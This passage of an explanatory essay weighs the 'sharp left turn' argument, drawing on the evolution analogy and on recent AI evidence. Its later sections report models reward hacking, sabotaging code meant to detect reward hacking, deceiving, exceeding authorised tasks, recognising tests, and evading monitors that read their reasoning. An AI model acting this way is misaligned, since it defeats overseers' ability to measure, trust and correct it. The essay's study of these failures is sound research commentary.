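The strong claim needs further support. Soares argues that small differences between two goals grow when a powerful system pursues one of them to an extreme. For example, most parents would still love their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. (*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on units of heredity, not on DNA molecules as such, so replacing DNA with another material needn't count as a failure.) Some people object that evolution can't want anything. Soares agrees but doesn't find this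 reassuring, because a powerful AI might conclude that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals, and not care about them anyway.

Cannell thinks all this is the wrong thing to look at. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. There are about 8 billion humans and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, and by his measure humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to break a species' alignment with fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. He admits that if this had happened to humans, we wouldn't be here to observe it.

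Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that produce large populations. A gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more, while making the whole species breed slightly less, will spread even if it drives the species extinct. People do badly by that standard, because they have fewer children than they could.

Cannell debated this with a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argued that selection always works through many individual failures, so alignment should be judged at the level of the species. TekhneMakre answered that few men are keen to donate sperm, and that human population growth was a side effect of technology, which people wanted for other reasons. TekhneMakre eventually dropped the claim that evolution has a goal humans could be misaligned with, but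 kept the narrower claim that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another.

Cannell conceded that his comparison, which relies on there being many AI systems whose individual failures average out, fails if the first very capable system takes over the world. He likened that to a single medieval person taking over the world by magic. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that the world this person created would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness, and called the equivalent for AI a high risk of doom. He thinks such a takeover is unlikely, but it is close to what Soares forecast.

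Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, defines success even more broadly. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), she describes natural selection as favouring whatever tends to exist, and notes that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through the galaxy. One commenter's reply seems right and also applies to Cannell's head count. Survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so it's unsurprising that humans are good at them. Developers hope an AI will keep goals that are not so widely useful, such as accepting shutdown.

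### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier step, the idea that evolution optimised humans for fitness at all. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) gives the example of a breeder who wants pale moths. In one generation of 100 moths, the gene variant for paleness has a fitness of 45 copies per original copy, and the variant for darkness has 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness, and the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was. In nature the target also keeps changing. Factory soot made dark moths better camouflaged in English cities, until the air got cleaner and the advantage reversed.

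On this view, humans still want what selection made them want, including sex, children, status and stories. Sotala also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that contraception broke the link with fitness. People limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers generally have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Modern people with few children may therefore be responding to their circumstances much as humans always have.

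A commenter accepted nearly all of this but denied that it helps. The commenter argued that moths become dark because darkness helps them survive, so survival and reproduction are still closer to the real target than any colour is. The commenter also said the worry is that old drives have different results in new surroundings, not that humans acquired new drives. The same would happen with an AI that pleased people only while they could switch it off.

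Sotala accepts that a system's behaviour may drift from its developers' intentions by some unknown amount when circumstances change, but he rejects the stronger conclusion that human evolution gives reason to expect a catastrophic amount. The commenter thought the argument needed only the weaker conclusion. That conclusion does show that a sharp left turn is possible, but to forecast one we need some idea of how far the system will drift, and we can't get that from human evolution.

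Pope also objects to the common description of modern life as the moment when humans left the environment evolution trained them in. Pope argues that no modern human was trained on the savannah, because each person's brain starts fresh and learns from the world around it. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two training runs of the same design on different data. We should expect them to turn out differently, and the difference isn't a case of one trained system behaving well in training and badly afterwards.

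Mowshowitz found this no more comforting, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data, and the results will depend on the details. Pope's distinction is also less clear for a system that never stops learning. For example, someone who first encounters contraception or video games at 40 still has the same brain, which continues to learn.

### Byrnes's replacement for evolution

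Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on the comparison with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others have looked for a closer analogy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes selective breeding. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to provide detailed lessons, and in January 2025 he offered a piece of fiction instead.

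In his story, a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream and exploring imaginary landscapes on screens. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. Ev never managed to make people want genetic fitness itself, and this mattered far more once they could remake their surroundings.

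Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AI, a human lifetime of learning to its training, and an adult human to the trained system. This analogy deals with several of the earlier objections. Ev writes the learning method and the drives directly, as an engineer would, so there is no slow genetic process for culture to overtake. The change isn't a one-off either. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years. He expects something similar from AI once it can learn autonomously, by generating ideas, judging them and building on the good ones without new human input.

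Byrnes thinks there's no answer to whether Ev should be pleased, because she is fictional and any number of goals could have led her to the same design. He claims only that she'd be surprised, and a surprise may be harmless. The story also rests on the same single history as Soares's analogy, and Ev specified very little. One commenter pointed out that developers train language models on case law, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people feel, which is a far more detailed guide to human wishes than a taste for sugar is to Ev's. Byrnes replied that nobody has yet tested whether motives learned this way survive prolonged autonomous learning.

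The largest difference is that Ev was absent for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI while it works, inspect its internals and correct it. Byrnes acknowledges that this "really changes the mental image". He has less faith in testing before release, because he has seen plenty of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. Supervision during use could help much more, if people understand the system's discoveries well enough to judge what it does next.

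## Do AI systems so far show capabilities outrunning alignment?

Since 2022, developers have trained several generations of much more capable AI systems, so there is now direct evidence as well as the argument from evolution. Some researchers think this evidence suggests the opposite of what Soares forecast, namely that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

### The case that alignment generalises further

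Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued for the reverse of the sharp left turn claim in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). In the summary given by *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, people usually find it much easier to decide what they want to happen than to work out how to make it happen. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. So if developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences already cover things nobody yet knows how to do. An AI that isn't sure what people want can ask them or act cautiously.

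This argument works best for outcomes that people can recognise. Someone who opposes plagues might still approve a long DNA sequence because they don't recognise that it encodes a pathogen. It also holds only if the AI cares about human preferences and doesn't merely know them, which is the point Soares disputes.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If developers let the model look things up in a database, they may have to retune RLHF, but Pope regards this as ordinary engineering. He adds that the inventors of these advances weren't even trying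 to keep the old alignment techniques working.

He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internals, such as interpretability. This is awkward for the DeepMind team's plan, which relies on interpretability to read a model's goals. Pope's 88 pairs are also predictions that he hasn't measured, though he suggested that researchers test a random sample of them. And in every pair, people introduced the advance and had time to adjust to it.

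Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than humans do. Or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running very fast cycles of biological experiments. He expects alignment techniques mostly to survive both, so neither would be a sharp left turn. The data route worries him more, because models get their values mainly from their data, and a model trained on earlier models' outputs could drift away from human values. But he thinks training a model to do something mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

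### The test that Byrnes is waiting for

Byrnes thinks this evidence comes from the wrong kind of system, one that doesn't yet learn autonomously by generating, judging and accumulating ideas. Humans do learn this way. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. He complains that Pope's explanation of human culture covers how people share ideas but leaves out how they judge and accumulate them.

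The judging can come from outside, as it did when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and the rules settled who had won. Mathematicians mostly rely on their own sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice. Byrnes cares about the difference because law, military strategy and running a company have no perfect outside judge. For the same reason, he rejects Pope's suggestion that the need for new experimental data will hold AI back. Some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others do, and published papers already contain a lot of useful data that nobody has analysed well.

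Like Soares's turn, autonomous learning doesn't require AI systems to build better AI systems. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, whereas language models have improved because people gave them more layers, more data and new training methods.

An AI that learned autonomously would keep discovering new options and so create its own distribution shift. As in Yudkowsky's argument, reality would go on correcting its beliefs but not its goals. Byrnes therefore thinks we can't tell whether good motives would last by observing today's models. One commenter replied that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was talking about a different kind of improvement, which hadn't started.

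However, he expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, and perhaps to take a couple of years. During that time, developers would have systems that learn autonomously to a limited degree, and could test whether those systems' motives change.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes wrote in his January 2025 review that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

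The proof shows how far an AI system can get with an outside judge such as Lean. It doesn't refute Byrnes, who said AI systems could already use judges of this kind. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If that's right, Pope's first route to a fast takeoff doesn't require AI systems with good judgement about law or philosophy.

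Lean can't account for all the judgement involved, either. It rejects faulty steps, but it doesn't show which unproved ideas are worth pursuing. Alpöge provided some of that judgement by choosing the approach and guiding Claude to a promising setting. But he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits it with a surprising choice that was central to the argument.

Claude had shown a little of the same judgement in the summer. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked an unreleased version to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but without being asked, it improved a known lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

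Systems can also accumulate results within a project. Anthropic describes one proof as a shared graph of 29,511 theorems. Each entry holds a statement and, once the system has accepted one, its proof. Later work can build on earlier entries, but results count as proved only if they pass a checker. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written before the Riemann proof, pointed out that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Riemann proof isn't a clear counterexample, because Alpöge describes its argument as a descendant of an older one.

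Recent proofs make it look harder for humans to follow each discovery and tell the AI what they want in light of it, as optimists often assume they will. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the Lean proof passed an independent check. But as of 22 November, his 265-page guide for human readers still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Two months earlier, Landymore's *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* (2026) reported similar trouble with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. People can now be sure that a result is true long before they understand it. However, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

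All this gives some support to the claim that capabilities generalise far, although developers can train models heavily in mathematics. It doesn't support the claim that alignment fails as capabilities generalise, since Claude worked on the problem it was given and asked for a human check in August.

### Byrnes's position in 2026

Byrnes was no more optimistic in February 2026, when he published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He thinks an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two practical ways. One is to imitate skilled humans, which he thinks is how language models get almost all their abilities. The other is consequentialism, or searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Systems of the second kind tend to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

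He concludes that language models behave decently because they imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless. For the same reason, he doesn't expect imitation to take them far beyond what humans already know. He thinks either a different kind of AI will go further, or developers will change language models so much that they lose what made them safe, so friendly AI agents do little to reassure him. He told Liron Shapira, who hosts the *Doom Debates* podcast, that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do, but he still put the chance of doom at about 90%. He had, though, called alignment not quite as hard as Yudkowsky thinks in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025).

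In the comments on the February post, Byrnes proposes a test: sealing millions of language models in a box containing a virtual world, leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and seeing whether they invent new sciences. He predicts that their errors would compound unless something kept selecting the ideas that worked, and that this selection would gradually dilute what they had learned from humans. A commenter objected that humans passed this test without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts, and asked why a good enough imitation of humans couldn't do the same. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying, but not the learning in between.

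He has also suggested a feasible experiment, which is to train a model on data with all linear algebra removed, give it linear algebra textbooks to read, and see whether it can extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail, because reading a textbook doesn't change its parameters. Another researcher thought that training might teach a model to write itself notes good enough to overcome this, and added that AI research already has well-developed concepts, so a system might automate it without inventing a subject as deep as linear algebra.

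The missing capability is continual learning, which companies are trying to develop. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Success would strain existing safety methods because, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out, many of them assume a single model that doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* compares a model that learns by changing its parameters with one that looks things up. Developers can delete a harmful document, but they don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. This is a more specific reason to expect alignment techniques to fail than Soares gave, and Pope's list of past advances doesn't cover it.

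### Two experiments in which good behaviour didn't carry over

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a small, clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters easily, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skill at the game had generalised to the new levels without the goal of getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

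This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's argument about training data. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so training didn't favour one goal over the other. The experiment supports a weak version of the DeepMind team's second claim, that alignment techniques fail. It doesn't support the other two, because the agent didn't become more capable and anyone watching could see the mistake and fix it.

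Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to real systems. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests for other bad behaviour, which nobody had trained into it. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

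They then applied RLHF, using ordinary conversations. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent. This is direct evidence for claim 2 on a modest scale, since a standard technique worked in one setting but failed to carry over to another. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did help. It still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

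The model seems to have inferred from its own behaviour what sort of character it was, then acted like that character in other situations. This doesn't look much like the mechanism Soares described, in which a capable system reasons its way out of its training. The tendency to infer character from behaviour could also help developers if they train good behaviour first. The researchers caught the problem and found a remedy, which counts against claim 3 (that humans can't intervene), at least for models of that ability.

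### Test results from late 2026

The most capable models don't cheat the most. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's much weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If greater capability by itself weakened alignment, we'd expect something closer to the reverse. These models come from different companies with different training methods, so the figures don't show that capability causes good behaviour, but they do show that a developer can make a capable model that rarely cheats on such tests.

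Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its previous attempt, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a newer model isn't always better aligned. But OpenAI noticed the problems, held the model back, and had a replacement out by November.

The replacement's test results are harder to interpret. According to its system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never cheats when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. A measured cheating rate of 0.8% would then mean that it cheats 8% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. A model that cheats equally rarely whether or not it recognises a test could recognise just as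 many tests and produce the same 0.8%. The score alone can't distinguish the two models, and it becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

Some optimists had a reply to this. They argued in late 2025 that alignment was more or less happening by default, and that although models were too weak to take over the world, they were also too weak to hide a plan to do so. Developers could read their chains of thought and found no such plans. That was a good argument at the time, but the system card also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Finding no such plans is therefore less reassuring than it was, though the test results don't mean that the model has anything sinister to hide.

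### How researchers interpret the record

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks models have become better aligned as they've become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes (*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, 2026). An agent that misbehaves half as often still causes five times as many incidents if companies run ten times as many copies. In this sense, capabilities can outrun alignment without a sharp left turn, even while every measure of alignment improves.

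Barak is most encouraged that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where human supervision alone could keep them safe. Developers have seen little scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. He warns that if models did start scheming, their situational awareness would make it hard even to measure their alignment.

Others point out that philosophers once worried that nobody could define happiness in computer code, but developers can now describe the behaviour they want in English, and a model largely understands what they mean. This makes alignment a problem that researchers can work on, which is more than most people expected before 2022. However, today's systems are probably the easiest case, because a model without lasting memory only has to stay aligned until its conversation ends.

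Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he also describes current models as pretty well aligned, but he is more pessimistic about the future. He thinks the hard part starts when humans can no longer check a model's work, and when long training on real-world tasks rewards the pursuit of power. If Barak is right about supervision, developers have already begun to face the first of these conditions without disaster.

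Soares has not changed his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that the central difficulty is the gap between systems too weak to overpower humanity and systems that could, because developers can only learn from the first kind but their methods have to work on the second. MIRI's *The Problem* (August 2025), which Soares co-wrote, likewise says that the field is nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence a deep and lasting concern for worthwhile goals. On this view, the good results of 2026 all come from systems too weak to overpower humanity.

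Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, disputes MIRI's view of what an AI would need to get through a sharp left turn safely. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), he accepts that AI systems may end up with strange motives that would diverge from human values under extreme conditions. But he argues that they need to avoid seizing power in the situations they actually meet, not to want an ideal future, and that alien motives might be enough for this. This is a much easier target than MIRI's, although an AI that learns autonomously would keep adding to the situations in which its motives have to be safe.
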